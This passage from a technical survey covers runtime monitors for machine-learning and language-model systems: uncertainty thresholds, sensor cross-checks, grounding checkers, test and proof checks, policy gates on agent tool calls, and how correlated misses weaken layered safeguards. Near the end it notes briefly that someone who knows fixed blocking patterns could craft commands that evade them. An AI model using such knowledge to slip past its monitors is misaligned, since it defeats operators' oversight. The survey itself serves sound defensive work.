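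*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method to robots and notes that the guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, so even a detector that gave random scores would have it.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether examples of other problems help to set a threshold for an unknown one. They applied the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and box methods to six image classifiers and exposed each to nine threats, including blurred images, unknown classes and deliberate attacks. They first chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score, but in 116 of 864 trials this rejected every image. This can happen because rejecting everything gives a high F1 score when most of the tuning images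 are errors.

They then used a measure called g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

A detector that catches 80% of errors and accepts 70% of correct answers scores 0.75, while one that rejects everything scores 0. Tuning on ordinary images plus examples of the actual threat worked best. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone worked at least as well as adding a collection of other threats. Scores on those other threats varied so much that they moved the threshold away from where it should have been.

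This approach still requires examples of the model's mistakes. The classifiers in the study were wrong on 7% to 27% of ordinary test images, which provided enough errors to choose a threshold using g-mean. If a model almost never fails in ordinary use, engineers have to choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate alone, and they won't know the threshold's miss rate on a new threat until they test it on that threat.

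### Testing whether the relevant features are present

EASA's guidance for aircraft lists three monitoring targets, which are the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Checks on operating conditions cover the input, and confidence or disagreement within an ensemble covers the output. A Mahalanobis detector reads the model's internal features but shows only whether they are unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a May 2026 paper by a Stanford team, proposes testing whether the features that the answer relies on are present.

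The team's model locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. An algorithm then approximates each description as a combination of at most eight patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary of 512.

To separate relevant atoms from incidental ones, the team used images from four sources with different visual styles, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. An atom that appears about equally often in all four probably represents something about runways, such as an edge or a marking, while one concentrated in a single source more likely represents that source's colours or texture. The team labelled the more evenly distributed half of the atoms "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". By their measure, about 82% of the model's reliance was on the contentful half.

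The monitor checks which atoms are present in a summary of the image, with *a*(*j*) = 1 if atom *j* is present and 0 if it is not:

*p* = sigmoid(*b* + *β*(1)*a*(1) + … + *β*(512)*a*(512)), with *b* ≤ 0 and every *β*(*j*) ≥ 0

With no atoms present, *p* is at most 0.5, so the monitor treats the answer as unreliable by default. Each atom can only raise *p*. During training, most of the weights fell to zero, which left about 34 atoms in use, 78% of them contentful. When the monitor rejects an image, an inspector can therefore see which features were missing.

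The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the test was easy because the acceptable images contained a runway and the unacceptable ones had all four runway corners outside the frame. The team calls the unacceptable images "out-of-model-scope", although Guérin and colleagues use that term for any input on which the model is wrong. The labels also have weaknesses. For example, if all four image sources show clear skies, an atom that represents clear sky will count as contentful.

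The test also leaves out the errors that would be hardest to notice during a landing. The model's typical error is 1.9 pixels, but the average is 4.4 because the errors on some images are much larger. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, even when the runway is clearly visible and all the expected features are present.

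## Checking results against independent evidence

A satellite receiver could reveal this kind of position error. It doesn't use the camera image, so a mistake in reading the image doesn't affect the position it reports. External checkers rely on similarly independent evidence, such as another sensor, a source document, a test run or a database record.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that monitors for neural networks usually have to measure a proxy for correctness, such as the network's uncertainty. Comparing outputs with outside evidence is a more direct check, but only for the properties the evidence covers.

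| Check | What goes in | What it compares | What comes out | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Labelled image, laser points | Shape of the scene and measured distances | Estimate of the labels' accuracy | Wrong labels on objects of the right shape |
| Second camera | Detections in two images | Objects found in each | Possible missed objects | Objects missed in both |
| Continuity | Detections in successive frames | Changes over time and plausible motion | Suspect detections | Errors that persist |
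| Grounding | Claims, source text | Each claim and the text | Supported, refuted or unverifiable | Errors in the source |
| Code tests | Program, tests | Actual and expected results | Pass or fail | Behaviour without a test |
| Proof checker | Formal statement, proof | Each step and the rules of logic | Accept or reject | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Permission rules | Proposed action, records | Recorded facts and policy conditions | Allow or block | Policies nobody has coded |

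### A second sensor

Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that uses a laser scanner to check a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a camera image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The scanner measures distances to objects with pulses of light. The monitor estimates the network's accuracy while the car is driving by testing whether the geometry of the labelled scene fits the laser measurements.

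Suppose the scanner is 1.8 metres above a flat road and sends a pulse downwards at an angle of 5°. If the network has correctly labelled that spot "road", the pulse should travel

distance = height / sin(angle) = 1.8 / sin 5° ≈ 20.7 metres

If the scanner measures 12 metres instead, the pulse has hit something about 75 centimetres above the road, so the checker can reject the label without knowing what the object is.

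None of the confidence or feature scores in the earlier example flagged the van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its side, but a laser check could. The laser points inside the cyclist's outline lie on the same flat surface as the points around it, whereas a real cyclist would be in front of the background. The laser is less able to distinguish the person pushing a bicycle from a rider, because the two have similar shapes. A simple sensor signal cannot confirm a label that depends on meaning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that checks against other sensors are very powerful, but mainly for tasks with a geometric component.

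A second camera can help find objects that a detector has missed. A monitor compares the detector's results on similar images from the two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible miss. The disagreement doesn't show which result is right, since the detector may have reported an object that isn't there, or a lamp post may hide a real one from the other camera. The detector may also miss the same badly lit pedestrian in both images, in which case the results agree and the monitor doesn't flag the miss.

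Another monitor in the survey compares plans instead of images. It checks the path a robot would take using its stereo cameras against the path it would take using a supervisory sensor, and flags inconsistencies. The monitor should therefore ignore differences between the sensors that wouldn't change where the robot goes.

All these comparisons assume the sensors are aligned. If a bump tilts the camera, the labelled image shifts relative to the laser points, and the checker may reject correct labels. Researchers have therefore built a separate monitor that uses motion-sensor data to check whether the camera is still in position.

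### Continuity over time

Some checks use knowledge of how the world behaves instead of a second instrument. A pedestrian does not vanish for a thirtieth of a second, so an object detector whose detections flicker during a video is probably making mistakes. If a detector finds a pedestrian in every frame from 1 to 12 except frame 11, the checker can mark frame 11 as a probable miss, but only after frame 12 arrives. At 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre between those two frames.

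Engineers can write such rules by hand or learn them from data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that learns how labels usually change between frames and how large objects usually are at each place in the image. A monitor for production lines, where objects move periodically, estimates how likely an object is to be at a given place and time and discards detections that don't fit. Another project translated rules from the highway code into logical assertions that software can test.

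These checks are less independent than a laser, because all the detections come from the monitored model and only the rule about how objects behave comes from outside it. A detector that labels the photograph on the van "cyclist" in every frame passes, because its labels are consistent.

### Claims and source documents

A grounding checker compares the statements in a model's reply with a source text. It usually splits the reply into claims, finds relevant passages and checks whether they support each claim. If the shop's assistant writes that returns are free and that customers have 60 days, the checker compares both claims with the returns terms, and might accept the first and reject the second.

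The check is still needed when the model has been given the document beforehand. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise supplied documents. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases.

Researchers commonly test grounding checkers on LLM-AggreFact, whose test set contains 29,320 claims with source texts and human labels from eleven collections. The score is balanced accuracy:

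balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, scores 79.5%, level with the best system on the public leaderboard in November 2026. It asks up to three language models about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Model size seems to matter little on this test. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a checker with 1 billion parameters and 77.4% for an established one with 7 billion.

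Similar scores can hide different errors:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Its first model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Its second model alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

Unsupported claims are hardest to catch when the rest of the text is right. In one collection of news summaries, the first model caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time.

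In ordinary use, most of the checker's flags could still be wrong. If 2% of an assistant's claims were unsupported and GauntletScore's average rates applied, only about 8% of the checker's flags would be correct.

GauntletScore also includes a fixed rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Where this rule decided the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The test set contains many more supported claims, so these are 0.45% of the unsupported claims and 0.47% of the supported ones. The gain and loss roughly cancel out, although the effect on the official score also depends on how the mistakes are spread over the eleven collections. Comparing numbers in free text is difficult because the same quantity can appear as "two weeks" or "14 days", and a sentence may contain several numbers that refer to different things.

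#### An audit of a medical checker

Most evaluations of systems that check and correct answers treat the checker's verdicts as the truth. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined the verdicts by hand. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with five passages from European cardiology guidelines. They tried four ways of finding the passages and ran each three times, which produced 606 flags on the first pass:

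| Result of the audit | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the flags marked a real error. Errors were so rare that even a low false-alarm rate could produce this result. The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so its 235 plainly mistaken flags amount to less than 2% of the correct claims.

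A physician then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. From the results, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong. By this estimate, the checker caught 284 of about 736 errors, or 39%, with a wide confidence interval of 23% to 75%. One accepted claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

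Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging at the end, not those it had accepted. The software also rewrote flagged claims, sometimes making correct ones wrong. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

A better checker would not solve the problem behind the 37 version mismatches. If the shop extends its returns period to 60 days but leaves the old terms in the checker's files, the checker will reject answers that give the new period and accept answers that give the old one.

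### Running the code

When a model writes a program, other software can run it and compare its results with the expected ones. The benchmark SWE-bench uses two kinds of tests to judge a patch, a proposed change to existing code. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the patch has fixed the problem. Regression tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards. A project can use both kinds of tests as a run-time check and reject any patch that fails.

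A test run is strong evidence because it shows what the program does, regardless of what the model wrote about it. But tests cover only some inputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a project that added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. Tests also rarely cover qualities such as readability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review patches that passed the benchmark's tests and found that the maintainers would not merge many of them.

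Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected others that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

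In one task, the model had to make a tool recognise Python type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A working solution that used any other name failed before the tests checked its behaviour.

The auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests let incomplete solutions pass.

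New features often have no ready-made tests, so coding agents write their own. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests separate good patches from bad ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, ran each agent's tests on all the patches for the same task, and compared the results with those of the official tests.

| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks without a single mistake |
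|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The tests that caught the most wrong patches rejected half of the correct ones. The last column sets a very demanding standard, because an average task has about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches and Lu and colleagues removed the easiest tasks. The first two columns are more relevant to an operator checking a single patch.

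"Correct" here means that a patch passes the official tests, which can themselves be arbitrary. In one task, a web server had to accept several network addresses in a setting. The official tests required the addresses in a certain order. GPT-5.6-sol's test accepted any order but required an error message when the setting was empty. The task description mentioned neither requirement, so some disagreements counted as the model's mistakes may not be mistakes.

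### Checking a proof

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. The checker rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a person or an unreliable model wrote it.

The checker cannot test whether the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies that statement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

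*Soteria* (2026) applies formal verification to the plans of language-model agents. Before the agent takes any step, the system checks that every tool call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible course of the plan complies with the policy. For the first property, it has to prove the following for each call:

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*(*v*)

Σ(*s*) is everything the earlier steps guarantee at point *s* in the plan, *g* is the condition for taking this branch, and *P*(*v*) is what the tool requires of its arguments *v*. Suppose the shop's refund tool requires that delivery was at most 30 days ago. A plan that looks up the order, counts the days and issues a refund only if the count is at most 30 passes the check. If the plan leaves out the 30-day condition, the proof fails and the system rejects the plan before it can issue a refund. The guarantee assumes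 that the tools behave as described. If the tool that counts the days starts from the wrong date, the proof is still valid but the refund may be wrong.

### Permission rules

A simpler arrangement checks each action when the agent proposes it. Researchers often test this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each task gives the agent a written policy, tools that read data and tools that change it (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The agent must make the requested change correctly in some tasks and refuse it in others.

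*LEANGUARD* (2026) translates the three policies into 45 Lean rules covering 43 tools. A language model drafts the rules, and people review and correct them. The rules cover only the part of each policy that tools can enforce. They leave out a requirement to be polite, for example, because it doesn't correspond to any tool call. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policy, so they can block actions that the policy allows.

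An agent can still complete its task after one of its actions is blocked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also turned the airline and retail policies into logical rules. The rules blocked an action if, for example, the agent had not obtained the customer's consent or had given the wrong details for a refund. In tasks where the rules blocked at least one action, agents followed the policy better and succeeded as often as they did without enforcement.

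#### A refund that the policy forbids

Suppose a customer received a kettle on 2 October and asks on 20 November to return it because they no longer want it. The shop accepts unwanted items for 30 days after delivery. The assistant has learned a 60-day period from other shops' terms, so it drafts a friendly reply promising a $39 refund. It also drafts a command to the payment system to refund order 7312.

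The content filter scores the reply at 0.01 or less for personal data, violence and self-harm. These scores are far below the shop's thresholds, so the filter would release the reply.

The shop also has a gate in front of the payment system. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a suitable format for its rules, in which each rule keeps the sentence of the policy that it enforces:

| Part of the rule | Value |
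|---|---|
| Name | refund_window |
| Type | Precondition, which blocks the action unless the condition holds |
| Tool | issue_refund |
| Condition | today − delivery date ≤ 30 days |
| Policy sentence | "Customers may return unwanted items within 30 days of delivery." |

The check then runs as follows:

1. The gate intercepts the refund command and finds the rule for that tool.
2. It reads the delivery date from the order record. Under the *NOMOS* design, facts can come only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, so the assistant's belief about the 60 days has no effect.
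3. It calculates that 49 days have passed. Since 49 is more than 30, the condition fails.
4. It blocks the command and returns an error with the rule's name and the policy sentence. The assistant can use these to write a new reply.

This check is more reliable than comparing numbers in free text because the record has a labelled field for the delivery date, so the software doesn't have to work out what each number in a sentence refers to.

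Blocking the payment does not withdraw the promise, so the shop has to hold the reply until the gate has decided. If the assistant promises a refund without issuing a command, the gate never runs. The software can therefore look for promised actions in every reply and apply the same rule to them. A pattern can find common wordings and a language model can find more, but both can miss some. The shop could also forbid the assistant from announcing refunds and have the payment software send the confirmation.

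Some agents make the comparison themselves. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes a sample log in which a support agent refuses a refund because the order is outside a 14-day window. A separate gate is still useful because it applies the rule even when the agent does not.

The gate depends on an accurate record and complete rules. If the courier marked the parcel as delivered three weeks before it arrived, the gate blocks a refund the customer is entitled to. It would also block a refund for a kettle that arrived broken, unless the shop had written a separate rule for faulty goods.

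### A second model with the same evidence

Some policies are hard to turn into rules. For example, whether a customer has agreed to a fee may depend on the whole conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore places a second language model between the agent and its tools to read the dialogue before any call that changes data.

A second model is a weak external checker if it receives only the text the first model had. Suppose two customers send the same request to return a kettle and receive the same reply. One kettle arrived on 2 October and the other on 2 November, but neither conversation mentions the date. Only one refund is allowed, and a checker that reads only the text can't tell which. A more capable model would have the same problem, but a simple rule with access to the order record would not. The second model may also have learned the same false 60-day period, since language models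 train on much of the same text.

A second model can help even without new evidence, as long as its errors differ from the first model's, because many errors do not come from missing information. One model may overlook a sentence or misread a number in its input, and another may read it correctly.

The cardiology study contains some evidence for both positions. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages and instructions as the original checker, and it repeated 113 of the checker's 235 plain mistakes (48%). But among the accepted claims that the physician reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator could use disagreement to choose which claims a person should read.

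#### Monitoring a closed medical model

Hospitals often use commercial models whose internal workings they cannot inspect. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for one such model, which looks for bleeding in brain scans. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the model, but its design and training data are secret. The monitor, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), runs the same scan through five other networks trained for the same task and counts how many agree with the commercial model.

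The table shows the results for 2,919 scans:

| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If a hospital reviewed every scan with any disagreement, it would catch 454 of the 592 errors, or 77%. It would also review 848 of the 2,327 correct results, or 36%. When all five networks agreed, the commercial model was still wrong in about 9% of cases.

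Most of the 138 shared errors were missed bleeds. The paper divides them into 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" cases, and its totals add up only if these words refer to the commercial model's answers. On that reading, the commercial model and all five networks missed bleeding in 117 cases. Many of the errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

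The networks also may not be fully independent of the commercial model. They were trained on a public collection of 18,370 scans, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the commercial model's developers used it too.

The benefit of the monitor depends on how common bleeding is among the patients. Fang and colleagues set separate thresholds for the two possible answers. When the commercial model reported no bleeding, EMM raised an alarm only if all five networks disagreed. They then assumed that a radiologist would correct every error among the flagged scans. The table gives the results for scans on which the commercial model reported no bleeding:

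| Patients with bleeding | Relative gain in accuracy | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At the 5% level, the commercial model's "no bleeding" answers were already 98% accurate, and the extra reviews improved accuracy little. For scans on which the model reported bleeding, the gain in accuracy far outweighed the unnecessary reviews at all three levels. At the 5% level, accuracy rose by 38% and unnecessary reviews made up only 0.14%.

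Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in their policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that performance differed by gender, age and racial group. They suspect that some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. A hospital would therefore need to test the monitor on its own patients before relying on the agreement score.

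## What a second and third check add

An operator adds a second check to catch errors that the first one misses, but the second check also rejects some correct results that the first one would have let through. How good this trade is depends on how much the two checks' mistakes overlap, which their separate miss rates don't show.

### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that put the benefits and costs on one scale. In the simplest case, every result is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. For a test set of *n* cases:

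safety gain = wrong results rejected / *n*

residual hazard = wrong results accepted / *n*

availability cost = correct results rejected / *n*

Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 120 of the wrong results and 80 of the correct ones. The safety gain is 0.12, and the residual hazard and availability cost are both 0.08. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.20, because the monitor either rejects an error or lets it through.

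Dividing residual hazard by the model's error rate gives the miss rate, here 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%. Dividing availability cost by the share of correct results gives the false-alarm rate, here 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. If these two rates stay the same as the model improves, the operator loses more correct results for each error caught. With a model that was wrong only 2% of the time, the monitor's safety gain would fall to 0.012 and its availability cost would rise to 0.098.

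Counting results in this way treats every error as equally harmful. The full definitions measure how each decision affects the later safety and progress of the whole system, which can considerably change how a monitor is rated. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They added image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and their monitor stopped the car if the contrast dropped or the detections were inconsistent between frames.

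| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches about three quarters of the errors with little downside on the first count, but on the second it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%, because a single alarm ends the drive. Another example is a drone looking for a place to make an emergency landing. A monitor that rejects a safe landing zone can make the outcome worse, so the safety gain for that decision is negative.

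### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad cases, and the system rejects a case if either check flags it. If their misses are independent, the system misses 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of bad cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and the system still misses 20%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two miss rates and *ρ* for the correlation between the misses:

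missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

For two checks that each miss 20% of failures, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the 4% expected if the misses were independent. The second check still cuts misses from 20% to 12%. If the checks tend to miss different cases, *ρ* is negative and the share that both miss is below 4%.

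Two checks that have nothing in common can still have correlated misses, because some cases are harder for both. Suppose half of the bad cases are obvious enough that neither check misses them, and each check misses 40% of the other half. Each check then misses 20% of all bad cases. If their misses within the hard half are independent, both checks miss 16% of that half (0.40 × 0.40), or 8% of all bad cases. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give only 4% (0.20 × 0.20).

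False alarms accumulate as checks are added. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good cases and these mistakes are independent, two checks reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% of good cases, three reject 14.3% and five reject 22.6%. Overlap between the mistakes lowers the total, which stays at 5% if all the checks reject the same good cases.

An operator can also reject a case only when both checks flag it. Independent checks with the same rates would then wrongly reject only 0.25% of good cases but let through 1 − 0.80² = 36% of bad ones. GauntletScore applies a version of this rule by requiring two models to agree on a contradiction.

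The formula assumes that both checks receive the same input, but in some systems an earlier layer rewrites the prompt before the next layer receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven defences around a language model and compared its behaviour with estimates from testing each defence separately. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more attacks succeeded than the estimates predicted. The rate of wrongly refused requests was also higher, at 83% rather than the predicted 60%. An operator therefore has to test the assembled system.

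Safety engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes its purpose as keeping a system safe even if some protections fail. The value of defence in depth depends on whether the protections fail at the same time, a question engineers studied in ordinary software in the 1980s.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

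The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

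Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. These shared faults came from subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so the faults don't seem to come from a shared teacher.

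Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They caution that the result applies to one small program and does not show that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

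The size of the overlap is hard to measure when failures are very rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case about once in 10 billion. Confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

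### Shared errors among language models

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of these questions. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, so two strong checkers may be less independent than two weak ones.

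A vote among such models can be less accurate than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

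The pattern is similar for other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For programming, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible with independent errors.

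These studies concern models that answer questions, predict events or write code. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) instead measured the overlap between checks. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands that delete data or reveal passwords, and 560 of them should be blocked. The five checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges, three of them from one company.

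| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers a stack is worth:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and the result is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.3. For the patterns and the judge, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and the result is about 2.1. Two judges are therefore worth little more than one, while the other pair is worth two full layers.

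Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, each pair it formed with another judge was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as a pair from one company. The patterns probably add more because they match the text whatever the apparent purpose, while a judge interprets what an action would do.

A check with a lower miss rate does not necessarily add more to a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a human as misses. But every group of three judges had already caught the additional actions, so the new rules added nothing to those stacks. Counted the same way, the original patterns caught 17 to 28 actions that a group of three judges had missed, depending on the group, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

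How escalations are handled makes a large difference to the miss rate. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if someone reviews and stops those actions, but 9.8% if nobody does.

A check can be independent of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. In the part of the test set covering cloud services and software infrastructure, the fixed patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions, compared with about 6% elsewhere. The low correlation is also less certain than it appears in the table. Yang found no significant correlation between the patterns and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. On risky scripts collected by another team, pairs of patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of the tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the patterns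 could write a command that avoids all of them.

### Three monitors for finding a runway

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues studied combines three kinds of check. The first tests whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone, which represents the operational design domain (ODD). The second looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) images by their brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. After the detector processes the image, a box monitor looks for activations unlike those that accompany correct detections. The researchers call this an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor because it is meant to detect the model's own errors.

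Dario and colleagues tested the system on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. They counted a result as wrong if the model missed the runway or reported one where there was none. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of their combined area. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

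The last two columns of the table follow from the published values:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 35% |
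| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 28% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard nearly in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. They also reject some images that the model handled correctly, and these make up 31.1% of all images. Since the model is right on 79.8% of images, the system loses 39% of its correct results (0.311 / 0.798).

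The separate safety gains add up to 0.127, but the combined gain is 0.097, so about a quarter of the sum is lost to overlap. Dario and colleagues describe the combination as nearly matching the sum. Independence is a more useful comparison, because even unrelated monitors sometimes catch the same error. If the three monitors missed errors independently, the share missed by all of them would be

(0.156 / 0.202) × (0.161 / 0.202) × (0.162 / 0.202) = 49%

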